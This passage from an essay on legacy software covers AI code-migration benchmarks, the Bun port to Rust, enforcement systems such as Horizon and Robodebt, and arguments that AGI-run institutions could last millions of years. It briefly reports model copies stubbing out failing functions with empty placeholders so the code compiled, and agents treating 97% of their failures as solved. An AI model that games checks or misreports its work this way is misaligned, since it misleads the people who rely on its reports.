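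Vals AI's *Code Migration* (2026) is the most useful independent test of AI translation. In version 1, a model must rewrite a working program in another programming language without internet access. Vals AI then runs the new program against tests the model never saw. The benchmark includes 30 open-source programs, each to be translated into four other languages, and 10 COBOL programs to be translated into Java. A separate check gives a score of zero to submissions that wrap the original program or copy the expected outputs.

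On 19 October 2026, OpenAI published two tests of its own in *Advancing coding in low‑resource programming languages*. Low-resource languages are those with little public code for models to learn from. In one test, MultiLangBench, a model must build a working database engine in each of 20 languages. In the other, it must move COBOL programs into modern languages without changing what they do. Engadget's *OpenAI says its models can help banks migrate from old COBOL programs* notes that OpenAI counts a migration as successful only if all its tests pass.

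| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Code Migration v1 (Vals AI) | 29 October 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 69.83% |
| Code Migration v1 (Vals AI) | 29 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 65.12% |
| MultiLangBench, all 20 languages (OpenAI) | 19 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 87.4% |
| MultiLangBench, Fortran only (OpenAI) | 19 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 83.5% |
| MultiLangBench, COBOL only (OpenAI) | 19 October 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 72.1% |
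| COBOL migration, high effort (OpenAI) | 19 October 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol | 97.9% |

Progress has been very fast. *OpenAI 增强 AI 模型攻克冷门编程语言，COBOL 迁移准确率飙至 97.9%*, from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol scored 5.4% on the COBOL migration test and 10.9% on building a database in COBOL. On Vals AI's test, a preview of Google's Gemini from February 2026 scored 17.31%, while Gemini 4 Argon scored 68.17% in October.

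The 97.9% needs some care. Exame's *OpenAI avança nos códigos antigos que ainda movem bancos* (2026) points out that OpenAI designed the tests itself and that they don't guarantee the same performance on a bank's systems. Vals AI's figures support this warning. Its 30 open-source programs count for three-quarters of the overall score and its COBOL programs for one quarter. GPT-6.1 Sol scored 65.12% overall and 63.5% on the open-source programs, so its COBOL score was

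(65.12 − 0.75 × 63.5) ÷ 0.25 ≈ 70%

The same model therefore passed about 70% of the hidden tests on Vals AI's COBOL programs but scored 97.9% on OpenAI's, under what seems to be a stricter standard, so OpenAI's programs were probably much easier. Vals AI's programs include batch processing, terminal screens and stored records, which are common in real COBOL systems.

A bank can't use a program that handles 70% of cases correctly. When GPT-6 Astra still led Vals AI's table, only Claude Fable 5 had exactly reproduced the tested behavior in any of the 120 open-source migrations, and it had done so in six. Vals AI has since revised the tests and changed the software that runs the models for version 1.1, so the two versions' scores aren't directly comparable.

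### The port of Bun

The most impressive completed migration is probably that of Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Sumner, Bun's creator, moved it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many of the memory errors that had been causing crashes. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5, a model from Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025 and employs him. He therefore has an interest in presenting the migration favorably, though outsiders can check much of his account.

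Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig, not counting comments. Sumner spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Zig patterns in Rust, and had it write a porting guide. He tried the method on three files before running it on all 1,448. For each file, one copy of the model translated the code, two others looked for errors, and a fourth applied the corrections. Up to about 64 copies worked at once. The first version had roughly 16,000 compiler errors, which are violations of the language's rules that prevent the code from running.

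The work took 11 days, from 3 to 14 May 2026, with one engineer supervising. It would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices, according to the Bun team's account. Sumner estimated that three engineers who knew the code well would have needed about a year, during which they could not have fixed bugs or added features. He says the team would never have done that, and would realistically have kept the old code and gone on repairing it. This tendency to keep the old code is inertia as defined earlier, and in this case the AI tools removed it.

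The rewrite depended on Bun's test suite, which was written in TypeScript and ran against the program from outside, so it worked equally well on the Zig and Rust versions. On Linux it made almost 1.4 million checks. When Sumner first asked the models to make the code compile, some of them replaced the functions that had errors with empty placeholders. Code like that compiles, but it would have failed the tests. He merged the new code only after every test passed on all platforms.

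The tests didn't catch everything. The Bun team counted 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and broke in the new version, and fixed them all. Most came from code that looked the same in Zig and Rust but behaved differently. In one case, Zig always ran an operation inside a check, but Rust removed both the check and the operation from the released version. Part of Bun then stopped working for users, although it still worked in the developers' own builds.

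By June, Anthropic's Claude Code was running on the new version of Bun. Willison (2026), a software developer, found evidence for this when he examined his copy of Claude Code and saw a Bun version number that hadn't been publicly released.

Bun was much easier to replace than a tax system. Its author was there to answer questions, users could stay on the old version if the new one failed, and there were no decades of customer records to convert. The port shows that AI can translate half a million lines of code when good tests already exist, but most owners of legacy systems have to create those tests first.

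### Testing without a ready-made test suite

AI can write tests as well. In the framework GitHub describes, one agent extracts the business rules, a second writes tests for them, and a third writes new code that passes the tests. But if the first agent misreads a rule, the second will write a test for the wrong rule and the new code will pass it.

Comparing the two systems on past transactions is safer because it catches misread rules, but only in cases that actually came up. Suppose a rule applies to one transaction in a million, and the owner replays two million. The chance that none of them uses the rule is

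0.999999²⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.135

With 100 such rules, the owner should expect to miss 13 or 14. AI could construct artificial cases for those rules if it finds them in the code.

AI agents often don't notice their own errors. *Legacy-Bench* (Tchourakov, Singhal and Reyes, 2026), written by employees of Factory, which sells a coding agent, tested 12 combinations of models and agents on legacy programming tasks. The best score of 42.5% no longer means much, because the models were tested in spring 2026 and are now old. The more useful result is that in 97% of failures, the agent treated the task as solved. This is partly because a faulty COBOL program may run normally and print a wrong number, while a faulty Java program often stops with a message that points to the error. In one payroll task, an agent calculated a health deduction as $275 instead of $125, and 24 of the 29 tests still passed.

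Newer models fail less often, but a lower error rate reduces the work of correcting errors much more than the work of looking for them. If a bank translated 1,000 programs with a 97.9% success rate, about 21 would be wrong. If agents still overlooked 97% of their failures, they would flag fewer than one of those 21, and the bank would have to check all 1,000 programs to find the rest.

### Moving data, switching over and accepting liability

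AI is less helpful in the later stages. It can write programs to convert old records, and it can flag records that look inconsistent. But many errors in old data are unresolved disputes. For Canada's Phoenix backlog, someone still has to decide what the government owes each employee, and the employee may disagree.

AI coding tools could make a failed switch to a new system less costly. Owners can return to the old system more easily if they have software that sends the new system's data back to it, but this software is expensive and goes unused if the switch succeeds. If AI makes it cheap, more owners could afford it. In the earlier worked example, halving the cost of a failure from £300 million to £150 million reduces the expected cost by £30 million.

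AI can't take responsibility for the result. Regulators fined TSB and its chief information officer for a failed migration, and presumably would have done the same if an AI tool had written the software. A manager may be more reluctant to approve code that nobody has fully read. For a change of more than a million lines, Sumner checked the review process and read a lot of the code himself against the original. A bank supervisor might not accept those checks for a system that holds people's savings.

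Neither Sumner's port nor Mistral's migration shows that a bank or government agency has moved a core system into production this way. Some may have done so without publishing the details. Until one publishes them, the evidence for the later stages will remain much weaker than for reading and translating code.

### The cost example with AI

In the worked example, switching would save £160 million and have an expected cost of £160 million, made up of £100 million for conversion and £60 million for the risk of failure.

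Suppose AI multiplies both systems' running costs by a, the conversion cost by c and the expected cost of failure by f. Replacement is then worthwhile if

160a > 100c + 60f

| What AI changes | Value of saving (£m) | Expected cost (£m) | Net gain (£m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 160 | 160 | 0 |
| Conversion cost halves | 160 | 110 | 50 |
| Conversion cost and both running costs halve | 80 | 110 | −30 |
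| Conversion cost, both running costs and chance of failure halve | 80 | 80 | 0 |
| Conversion cost halves, both running costs fall by 20% | 128 | 110 | 18 |
| Conversion cost halves, chance of failure doubles | 160 | 170 | −10 |

If AI halves only the conversion cost, the owner should replace the system. But if it also halves the running costs of both systems, the old one costs £10 million a year and the new one £6 million. Replacement then saves only £4 million a year, worth £80 million in total, so the owner should keep the old system. With the conversion cost halved, replacement stops being worthwhile once running costs fall by more than about 31%. AI can therefore lead owners to replace old systems or to keep them longer, depending on which costs it reduces most.

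Running costs might not fall that far, because they include hardware, licenses and operators as well as programming. If programming makes up 40% of them and AI halves that share, running costs fall by 20%, and replacement is still £18 million cheaper.

AI could also extend the life of old systems by easing the shortage of people who can maintain them. In the earlier version where the old system's running cost rose by 1% a year, replacement brought a net gain of £100 million. If costs were rising only because few people still knew COBOL, an AI tool that could maintain COBOL would stop the rise and eliminate that gain, even if it didn't reduce today's costs.

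Fast progress in AI also strengthens the earlier argument for waiting. If the conversion cost is about to halve again, even an owner who could gain £50 million by switching now should wait a year, because the later gain would be worth about £71 million today.

AI coding tools would make it cheaper for supporters of an AI-enforced arrangement to keep its system running, but also cheaper for opponents who gained power to replace it.

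### How long AI-written code lasts

If AI replaces a 50-year-old system with code that nobody can maintain, the owner will soon need another replacement. The evidence so far doesn't suggest that this is typical, but it covers only a short period.

Musfiqur Rahman and Emad Shihab's *Will It Survive?* (2026) tracked more than 200,000 pieces of code from AI agents and humans in 201 open-source projects. At any given age, agents' lines were 16% less likely to be modified than human lines, although many programmers had expected AI-written code to be disposable. Fixes for faults made up 26.3% of changes to agents' code and 23.0% of changes to human code. Individual agents differed from each other more than agents as a group differed from humans.

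A lower rate of change could mean that the code was good, or that programmers avoided code they hadn't written and didn't understand. Spinellis and colleagues faced the same problem in interpreting old lines with a "don't touch" status. Coding agents only came into wide use in 2025, so nobody can yet know how their code will fare after ten years.

Markus Borg and colleagues tested maintainability more directly in *Echoes of AI* (2025), an experiment with 151 participants, nearly all of them professional developers. The first group added a feature to a Java program, with or without AI assistants. New participants then changed the resulting code without AI, and took about as long with the AI-assisted code as with the rest. This is reassuring, but the experiment tested developers using AI on a fairly small task, not agents writing a whole system.

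GitClear, which sells code-analysis software, found more worrying signs in 211 million changed lines. Between 2021 and 2024, the share of moved lines, usually a sign that programmers are reorganizing code, fell from about 25% to under 10%. The share of copied lines, like the duplicated overtime calculation in the payroll example, rose from 8.3% to 12.3%. But GitClear couldn't tell which lines AI had written, so other changes in programming may explain part of the trend. Vals AI found that the models that pass the most tests don't always write the most readable code.

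Sumner tried to keep Bun maintainable by making the new code follow the old code closely. He thinks anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust version, so the team's knowledge carried over. But this approach also carries over the old design and its technical debt.

Readability may matter less if AI does the maintenance, but the owner then depends on access to the AI. *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* reports that US export controls had made the model used for the port unavailable when Gergely, who writes the Pragmatic Engineer newsletter, met Sumner. An owner whose staff could no longer change the code by hand would have had to find another model. That might not have been too hard, since the top three models on Vals AI's test come from three different companies and score within about two percentage points of each other. But all three companies are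 American, so US restrictions could affect them all.

### Whether translation was ever the obstacle

Skeptics think cheaper code will make little difference, because owners mostly struggle with verification and organization. *Lost in Translation* (Thomas, 2026), written by an IBM executive and published the day the company's shares fell, argues that translating code is different from modernizing a platform. IBM profits when customers keep their mainframes, but the history of failed replacements supports the argument. TSB's board accepted an unrealistic schedule, and the managers of Phoenix removed functions and canceled the pilot. Better translation would not have prevented these decisions. OpenAI, which has the opposite commercial interest, also says that production use still requires expert review and testing against the owner's business rules.

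How much AI lowers the total also depends on which costs it cuts. Suppose that of the £100 million conversion cost, £30 million goes to reading and translating code and £70 million to testing, data, training and switching over. If AI cuts the cost of reading and translating code by 80%, the total falls only to £76 million. To reach the £50 million in the example, AI would also have to cut the other £70 million by about 37%.

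The best reply is that AI also reduces some of those other costs. Since the port, automated tests have run Bun's parsers, the parts that read structured text, 100 billion times with deliberately odd input. Claude investigates the faults found and proposes repairs, which humans review. Cheap code also lets an organization build a trial version, learn from its failure and throw it away, which is much harder after spending £100 million. Phoenix's managers might also have kept the functions they removed if programming had been cheaper.

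I think the skeptics are right about today's bottleneck but less convincing about where it will be in ten years. AI is already getting better at testing, which is largely technical work, unlike agreeing on what the rules should be.

If AI makes customization nearly free, the Canadian government, for example, will have even less reason to simplify its pay rules. It could then replace all the old code and keep every old rule.

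## How software that already enforces rules has lasted and ended

Canadian public servants want to replace the Phoenix pay system because they want to be paid correctly, and they don't object to having a pay system. But people subject to enforcement software may want it gone even if it works perfectly, because it records their debts, blocks their payments or supplies evidence against them. They can sue, campaign for a new law or refuse to cooperate, however old the code is.

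Many systems both serve and enforce, though, and their owners may still need the software after the enforcement stops.

### Horizon and the prosecutions built on it

Subpostmasters, the self-employed managers who run most UK Post Office branches, have used the Horizon accounting system since 1999 to sell stamps, take bank deposits and keep their accounts. When a branch had less cash than Horizon's records showed, the Post Office usually made the subpostmaster pay the difference. It also prosecuted many subpostmasters for theft, fraud or false accounting. In England and Wales it could bring these cases itself, without the police or public prosecutors.

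Some of the shortfalls existed only in the records. In 2015, at Dalmellington in Scotland, the screen froze while a subpostmaster was confirming a delivery of £8,000 in cash, and Horizon recorded the delivery again each time the subpostmaster pressed the key. It recorded four deliveries in total, so the branch appeared to be £24,000 short.

English law made such errors hard to challenge. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in a criminal trial had to show that the computer had been working properly. Parliament repealed that requirement, and courts went back to presuming that a computer works correctly unless there is evidence that it doesn't. Subpostmasters had to find that evidence, but Fujitsu, which supplied and ran Horizon, held the error logs. The Ministry of Justice did not ask for views on changing the presumption until January 2025.

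Such a presumption can be right about nearly every record and still lead courts to convict innocent people. Suppose 12,000 branches drew up accounts every month for 20 years, and a software error created a false shortfall in one set of accounts out of every 10,000:

12,000 × 12 × 20 ÷ 10,000 = 288 false shortfalls

Prosecutors looked at the accounts of branches with shortfalls, where software errors were much more common than in accounts as a whole.

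More than 700 Post Office branch managers were convicted of crimes between 1999 and 2015, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. One subpostmaster, Alan Bates, took his complaint to the magazine Computer Weekly in 2004, and in 2009 the magazine published the stories of seven people with unexplained losses. The Post Office hoped that convictions would discourage such complaints. After one conviction, its head of criminal law told colleagues that the result would stop others "jumping on the Horizon bashing bandwagon", according to Computer Weekly's *Post Office Horizon scandal explained*.

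The prosecutions had largely stopped before any court ruled against the software. In 2013 a barrister advising the Post Office, Simon Clarke, warned that its expert witness from Fujitsu had not told courts about bugs he knew of. This made new cases very hard to bring, but the Post Office didn't pass the advice on to the people already convicted.

Bates and 554 other claimants then sued. In 2019 the High Court found "bugs, errors and defects" in Horizon and a material risk that they had caused shortfalls, according to The London Economic's *Post Office pay £47m to extend Horizon IT contract for another year*. The appeal courts began quashing convictions, but each person had to come forward individually. Computer Weekly reported that when 86 convictions had been quashed, hundreds of people had still not appealed.

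A television drama made the scandal a national issue in January 2024. That May, Parliament passed a law quashing the remaining convictions in England, Wales and Northern Ireland, with a few exceptions, and Scotland passed a similar one. The government accepted that this would clear some guilty people too, because reviewing every case would have taken years.

### Why Horizon outlived the scandal

The Post Office still runs Horizon, for reasons given in its notice *1 Year Extension of the Horizon Services Agreement* (March 2025), which extended Fujitsu's contract to March 2026. Horizon combines five systems, for financial services, banking, government services, mail and retail, and its code uses outdated versions of programming languages. The extension was worth £63 million, including £21 million for technical debt.

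The same notice removed Fujitsu's duties to support court cases, litigation and prosecutions. Nearly everything else in the contract stayed the same, apart from one payment and banking service. The Post Office could therefore remove the enforcement by amending the contract, without replacing the software.

In November 2025 the Post Office extended the contract again, to March 2027, for £41 million, and warned that it might need another 6 to 12 months. The contract is now worth about £2.5 billion, up from £847 million originally, partly because of inflation. The Post Office wrote in both notices that it could not simply hand Horizon to another supplier. That claim should be treated with some caution, because procurement law required the Post Office to justify extending the contract without a competition, and by the second notice it was already looking for a company to take Horizon over.

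Two attempts to replace Horizon had failed by then. The Post Office tried to move to IBM in 2015 but went back to Fujitsu. It later tried to build its own system, whose budget grew from £180 million to £1.1 billion before government reviewers rated the project "currently unachievable", according to Computer Weekly's *Can the Post Office project to replace Horizon be rescued*.

In 2026 the Post Office signed a contract with Accenture, a consulting firm, to take over running Horizon from Fujitsu. It then hired OneView Commerce to supply new counter software and Escher to supply a component for setting up individual transaction types. Computer Weekly's *Eradicating Fujitsu and Horizon from the Post Office, step by step* reports that the Post Office's technology chief, Paul Anastassi, had promised that Fujitsu would be gone by summer 2027 and every trace of Horizon by 2030. The Post Office's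 official announcement, *All suppliers now in place for Horizon replacement programme*, describes a phased switch but gives no dates.

Horizon has more than 80 components, and Fujitsu manages only about half of them, so removing the supplier is much easier than removing the system. If Anastassi's date is right, the code will have outlasted the prosecutions by about 15 years.

The state has paid most of the cost of the Horizon scandal. By 30 September 2026, about £1,731 million had gone to more than 14,000 claimants, according to the Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *New action on redress for postmasters affected by Post Office scandals*. In July, Fujitsu had still not paid victims directly, according to LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout*. At the end of November, the police were focusing on 15 suspects but had not submitted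 files for charging decisions, and the public inquiry had not published its final report.

Apart from Horizon's code, the Post Office's commitment to defending it lasted longest. The inquiry's chairman concluded in July 2025 that senior staff knew, or should have known, that Horizon could make errors, according to Neighbourhood Retailer's *Official inquiry finds Post Office scandal had “disastrous impact” on victims*. Better software would have prevented many of the false shortfalls, but the Post Office chose to treat the shortfalls as crimes.

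### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme had a different fault. Its computers did the arithmetic correctly, but the rule they applied was unlawful.

The scheme looked for people who had been overpaid welfare benefits. The government piloted it in 2015 and automated it in 2016. The welfare agency compared what people had reported earning each fortnight with their yearly income in tax records. If the two didn't match and the person couldn't explain why, the agency spread the yearly income evenly across the fortnights and calculated a debt from the result.

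Suppose a woman earns A$1,500 a fortnight for half the year, then loses her job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half. The benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$100 that she earns in the same fortnight. She earns nothing while claiming, so she is entitled to the full amount. Averaging gives her an income in every fortnight of

(13 × A$1,500) ÷ 26 = A$750

On that income her benefit would have been

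A$500 − 0.5 × (A$750 − A$100) = A$175

The agency would conclude that it had overpaid her by A$325 in each of 13 fortnights and demand A$4,225, though she owed nothing. The method is accurate only for people with steady earnings, but many people on benefits have irregular work.

Staff used to investigate about 20,000 such mismatches a year by hand. Under Robodebt, the agency sent about 20,000 letters a week at its peak. Recipients had to find payslips that could be several years old, and if they didn't, the agency used averaged income. It took money from tax refunds and sent unpaid debts to private collectors.

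In 2014, before the scheme started, lawyers in the government's social services department had warned that averaging income was inconsistent with the law, which based benefits on income in each fortnight. From 2017 a tribunal member, Terry Carney, set aside several debts for the same reason. His decisions were unpublished and bound the agency only in those cases. The agency didn't appeal them, which avoided a court ruling that would have applied to everyone.

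A legal challenge could also end when the agency dropped the debt in dispute. After Madeleine Masterton sued in early 2019, the agency recalculated her debt as zero. It refunded the next claimant, Deanna Amato, but her lawyers kept the case going by claiming interest. In November 2019 the government stopped raising debts based on averaging alone, and days later it conceded in the Federal Court that Amato's debt was invalid. By then the solicitor-general had advised that the method was unlawful.

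The government announced in May 2020 that it would refund A$721 million. The next year, a judge approving a class action settlement put the debts claimed from some 433,000 people at about A$1.76 billion. The settlement added A$112 million in compensation, and in September 2025 the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

A Royal Commission reported in July 2023 that Robodebt had been "crude and cruel" and neither fair nor legal. It found that officials had kept the legal problem from ministers and that ministers had failed to ask about it. It also estimated that the scheme, which was meant to save money, had cost the government a net total of about A$565 million.

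Robodebt could end without a replacement because nobody relied on its income averaging to get paid. The rule that people must repay genuine overpayments remained, as did the matching of tax data and ISIS, the 1980s mainframe system that pays the benefits. In 2023 the Australian government abandoned a replacement for the part of ISIS that calculates entitlements, after spending A$191 million on it.

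For years the agency had also used another unlawful calculation, income apportionment, which spread earnings across fortnights when a payslip didn't match the benefit period. In 2025 Parliament retrospectively validated its use and offered affected people small payments.

### The DAO theft and its reversal

The Australian government could stop Robodebt by instructing its own agency, but some programs have no owner who can order them stopped. A blockchain is a record of transactions. Many computers keep identical copies of it and add to it under shared rules. A smart contract is a program stored on a blockchain, and the network's computers run it whenever someone sends it a transaction. Once it is stored, not even its designers can edit it unless they included a way to change it.

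The DAO was an investment fund built as a smart contract on Ethereum, a blockchain launched in 2015. In spring 2016 it raised about $150 million worth of ether, Ethereum's currency. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it in words.

A flaw in the code made the contract send ether to a withdrawing investor before reducing the investor's balance. On 17 June an attacker exploited this with a second contract that responded to each payment by immediately requesting another. For example, an attacker with 100 ether in the fund could withdraw 100 thirty times, for a total of 3,000, before the contract reduced the recorded balance. The 17 June attacker took about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million.

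The fund's rules kept that ether locked for several weeks, which gave Ethereum's users time to argue about whether to reverse the theft. Supporters of a reversal thought it absurd to let a thief keep the money because of a programming mistake. Opponents replied that if a majority could undo this transaction, it could undo any other, and no contract on Ethereum would be safe from politics. In an informal vote weighted by holdings, about 87% favored a reversal, but holders of only about 5% of all ether took part.

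On 20 July most of the network's miners, who ran the computers that added new transactions, switched to a modified version of the software. It left the DAO's code unchanged but moved all the fund's ether to a new contract, from which investors could get their money back.

The majority stopped recognizing the attacker's ether, but it couldn't make everyone else do the same. A minority refused to switch and kept extending the original record, so the network split into two chains with the same history up to that day. On the minority's chain, Ethereum Classic, the theft was never reversed, and people have kept that chain running since.

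### Tornado Cash under sanctions

A government tried and failed to stop Tornado Cash, software that makes ether payments hard to trace. Users deposit a fixed amount, such as 10 ether, and keep a secret code. Later they withdraw the same amount to a new address by proving mathematically that one of the deposits is theirs, without revealing which one. In 2020 the developers gave up their power to change the main contracts.

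The only rule this software enforces is that anyone with a valid code can withdraw, even if others object. That makes it a different kind of enforcement software from Horizon, but it is relevant here because the rule stayed in force despite opposition from the US Treasury.

On 8 August 2022 the Treasury put the contracts' addresses on its sanctions list. It said North Korean hackers had laundered more than $455 million through them. The project's website went offline, the code-hosting service GitHub removed the project's code, and companies that connect users to Ethereum blocked access. Usage fell sharply, but the contracts kept processing deposits and withdrawals.

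Many of the people who added blocks of transactions to Ethereum also began leaving Tornado Cash out. By November 2022 nearly 80% of blocks came through services that excluded sanctioned addresses. This sounds like an almost complete ban, but anyone willing to include the transaction could add it to the next block. If 80% of blocks exclude a transaction, it has to wait on average for

1 ÷ 0.20 = 5 blocks

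Ethereum adds a block every 12 seconds, so the wait is about a minute. The chance of waiting more than five minutes is 0.80²⁵, or about 0.4%. Anton Wahrstätter and colleagues found in *Blockchain Censorship* (2023) that the real delay was shorter, though it rose from about 16 seconds in August to 29 in November.

The refusal could have worked if a large enough majority had also rejected every block that contained a Tornado Cash transaction. The miners who reversed the DAO theft had coordinated similarly. Nobody organized such an effort to enforce the sanctions, and many in the Ethereum community would have resisted.

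Instead, the sanctions ended after six Tornado Cash users sued with the support of Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange. In November 2024 a federal appeals court ruled that the sanctions law covered only property, and that contracts nobody can own, control or change are not property. The Treasury removed Tornado Cash from its sanctions list in March 2025.

Prosecutors had more success against the developers, although the contracts kept running throughout both cases. A Dutch court sentenced Alexey Pertsev to more than five years in prison in 2024, and he appealed. In August 2025 a US jury convicted Roman Storm of conspiring to run an unlicensed money transmitting business but could not agree on two other charges.

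### What an uneditable contract depends on

Tornado Cash's code needed no programmer after 2020, but it ran only because thousands of other people kept Ethereum running. They supply the computers and electricity and install new versions of the network's software. In September 2022, a month after the sanctions began, they replaced the method Ethereum's computers use to agree on new blocks. Tornado Cash's contracts survived the change because Ethereum's developers had taken care to keep old contracts working.

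Changes to Ethereum can break contracts that already run on it. Users pay a fee for each operation a contract performs, and in December 2019 Ethereum raised the fee for reading stored data. Developers had written hundreds of contracts on the assumption that, when receiving money, the contracts could read stored data within a small fixed fee limit. After the change, those contracts could no longer accept some payments, although their code hadn't changed.

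Operators who don't update their software can also disrupt services. In November 2020 Infura, a company that many applications use to reach Ethereum, was running an outdated version of the network's software. Because of a bug in that version, Infura's computers and the rest of the network differed on which transactions were valid. Several applications stopped working, and some exchanges suspended withdrawals.

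Ethereum pays for this upkeep with user fees and newly created ether, and the new ether slightly dilutes the value of everyone's holdings. This works only while ether is valuable. Ethereum Classic, whose currency is worth much less, shows the risk. Three times in August 2020, attackers gained enough computing power to outpace its miners and rewrote thousands of recent blocks. Its old contracts were intact, but people could no longer trust the latest payment records.

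Users also need a way to reach a contract. In early 2024 someone slipped malicious code into a widely used web page for Tornado Cash, and it copied the secret codes users needed to withdraw their money. The main contracts worked as designed, but they would have paid anyone who had a stolen code.

An uneditable contract therefore removes one kind of upkeep, but its survival still depends on people who may have no interest in it. Most of Ethereum's operators kept Tornado Cash running only because they were maintaining the network for its other uses.

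### Courts, politics and refusal against decay

None of these systems stopped enforcing its rule because its code, hardware or specialists gave out.

| System | What ended | What continued | Who paid for upkeep | Who tried to end it | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon | Prosecutions and convictions | Code and branch services | The Post Office and taxpayers | Subpostmasters and journalists | Legal advice, courts and Parliament |
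| Robodebt | Debts from averaging alone | Data matching, benefit payments and the duty to repay | Taxpayers | Benefit recipients and their lawyers | A court case and the government's own legal advice |
| The DAO | The fund, and the attacker's claim on the main chain | The theft on Ethereum Classic | Miners, paid in ether | Investors and developers | Most miners switching software |
| Tornado Cash | US sanctions | The contracts and their service | Ethereum's operators, paid by users and holders | The US Treasury | Nothing so far |

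Technical defects still mattered. The High Court ruled against the Post Office because of Horizon's bugs, and a bug in The DAO led to the reversal. But Horizon's faults weakened enforcement only when people used them as evidence. They went on for years without stopping a single prosecution by themselves. Robodebt is the clearest case of enforcement ending for non-technical reasons, because its software did what its owners wanted and they could afford to keep it running.

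Using the courts to end enforcement can be very slow. In Britain, twenty years passed between Bates's complaint and the statute. In Australia, the agency stopped relying on averaging alone five years after the first legal warning. Officials in both countries had advice that should have stopped the practice much earlier, so the delay came mostly from the institutions' commitment to it.

The comparison also suggests that the difficulty of replacing software protects the services it provides more than the rules it enforces. Horizon is hard to remove because 11,500 branches need it to serve customers, whereas the Australian agency could stop Robodebt's averaging almost at once. Someone who wanted to make enforcement permanent might therefore build it into a system that many people need for other reasons. Horizon shows that this strategy can fail, since the Post Office dropped the prosecutions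 and kept the rest of the system. But keeping the system also left the means of enforcement in place, because its records could support prosecutions again if the law and the Post Office's leaders allowed it.

The four cases were chosen because they are well documented, so they can't show how enforcement software usually ends. Lawsuits and inquiries leave thousands of pages of evidence, while a parking authority that quietly abandons a broken camera leaves almost none. Robodebt was also too short-lived to become a legacy system, so it had little time to decay.

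Some enforcement software lasts because few powerful people want it gone. British police have checked criminal records on the Police National Computer since 1974. According to Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système*, its replacement was due in 2020, but the government is still paying to run both systems and expects to retire the old one in late 2027 or early 2028. When the Home Office looked for a company to maintain the old system for another year, nobody responded, so it dealt directly with Fujitsu. The old code will probably be retired because it is hard to maintain and has a replacement, and the police will go on checking records.

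When software that enforces a rule decays and stops working, the restriction can also remain. In the late 1990s and 2000s, game publishers used SafeDisc to check that a player had the original disc. It relied on a Windows component with security flaws, which Microsoft left out of Windows 10 in 2015. Many of the games then would not start, even for people who had bought them. Similarly, if people needed an AI system's approval to travel or use a bank account, opponents who stopped paying for the system and waited for it to fail could find that people were still locked out.

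The biggest limit is political. The subpostmasters and the Australian benefit recipients could sue their governments in independent courts, and journalists could report what happened. Even so, Bates needed 15 years to get a judgment. A government that controlled its courts and press could have kept either scheme going for much longer, if it kept paying for upkeep.

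## Whether AI-run enforcement could keep itself working

Horizon, Robodebt and Tornado Cash all depended on people who kept the computers running, and those people could have stopped. If AI systems did the upkeep as well as the enforcement, a government would no longer need those people. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman argue in *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that an institution run this way could last for millions of years.

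### The argument for institutions that last millions of years

The argument starts from artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human. With AGI, founders could store their goals in far more detail than a written text allows. Nobody can ask the people who wrote the Bible about a new technology, but a weapons treaty's founders could explain its purpose to an AI model at length, and the stored model could later judge weapons the founders had never imagined.

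The stored goals would not have to change over time, because computers can compare several copies of a file and correct any that differ. If the copies are spread around the world, an earthquake or a fire can destroy only some of them, and the institution can make new ones from the rest.

AI workers would then carry out the goals. They don't age, and the institution could reset them to an earlier state. For a hard case, it could start a fresh copy of the original model, give it only the relevant facts, and ask for a judgment. It could also brief several copies differently and see whether they agreed. Some workers would have to learn a lot on the job, which might shift their goals, so copies that had learned less would supervise them.

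This part of the argument requires solving the alignment problem, the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Nobody has solved it. Finnveden and his coauthors think an institution of this kind needs to solve only an easier version, because human-level AI would be enough, small differences between the AI's values and the founders' would be tolerable, and an institution without rivals could use slow and expensive methods.

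They also assume that the institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up. It could then run enough loyal AI systems to watch everyone who might threaten it. The founders wouldn't have to pay for all of this at once, because they could first make the institution stable for a few decades and use that time to make it more stable.

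Finnveden and colleagues are most confident that an institution could remain stable for millions of years on Earth, because it could do so by halting economic growth and technological progress. Leaving aliens aside, they think it more likely than not that a society could be stable for a trillion years. The remaining limits they list are alien civilizations, the eventual end of usable resources, and physical events that affect the whole universe. They are confident that an institution could store its goals and defend itself, but less sure that AI systems would keep the same goals as they learned. They discuss whether such stability is feasible and say little about how likely anyone is to attempt it.

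In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill restates the argument using the example of a constitution that AGI enforces. The founders would store the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, in several places and reload the original from time to time to check its successors. He compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to interpret the US Constitution. A single country could do this within its borders, and two countries could enforce a treaty the same way if each could verify that the other's military and police AI obeyed the treaty.

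The evidence on neglected software doesn't refute this argument, because the institution would do its own upkeep. But the evidence helps show what that upkeep would have to cover.

### Three copies and a vote

Suppose an institution keeps its rules and its model in three places, and each copy has an independent 0.1% chance of becoming faulty in any year. Once a year it compares the copies, accepts the version that at least two share, and repairs the third. The record is lost only if two or more copies become faulty in the same year:

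3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 0.000003

That is about three failures in a million years of operation, compared with about 1,000 for a single copy.

If a common-mode failure, such as a bad update that every site installs, had a yearly chance of 1 in 10,000, it would occur about 100 times in a million years. That would make it over 30 times more likely than a failed vote.

| Copies | Failures per million years from independent faults | Failures per million years including common-mode failures |
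|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,100 |
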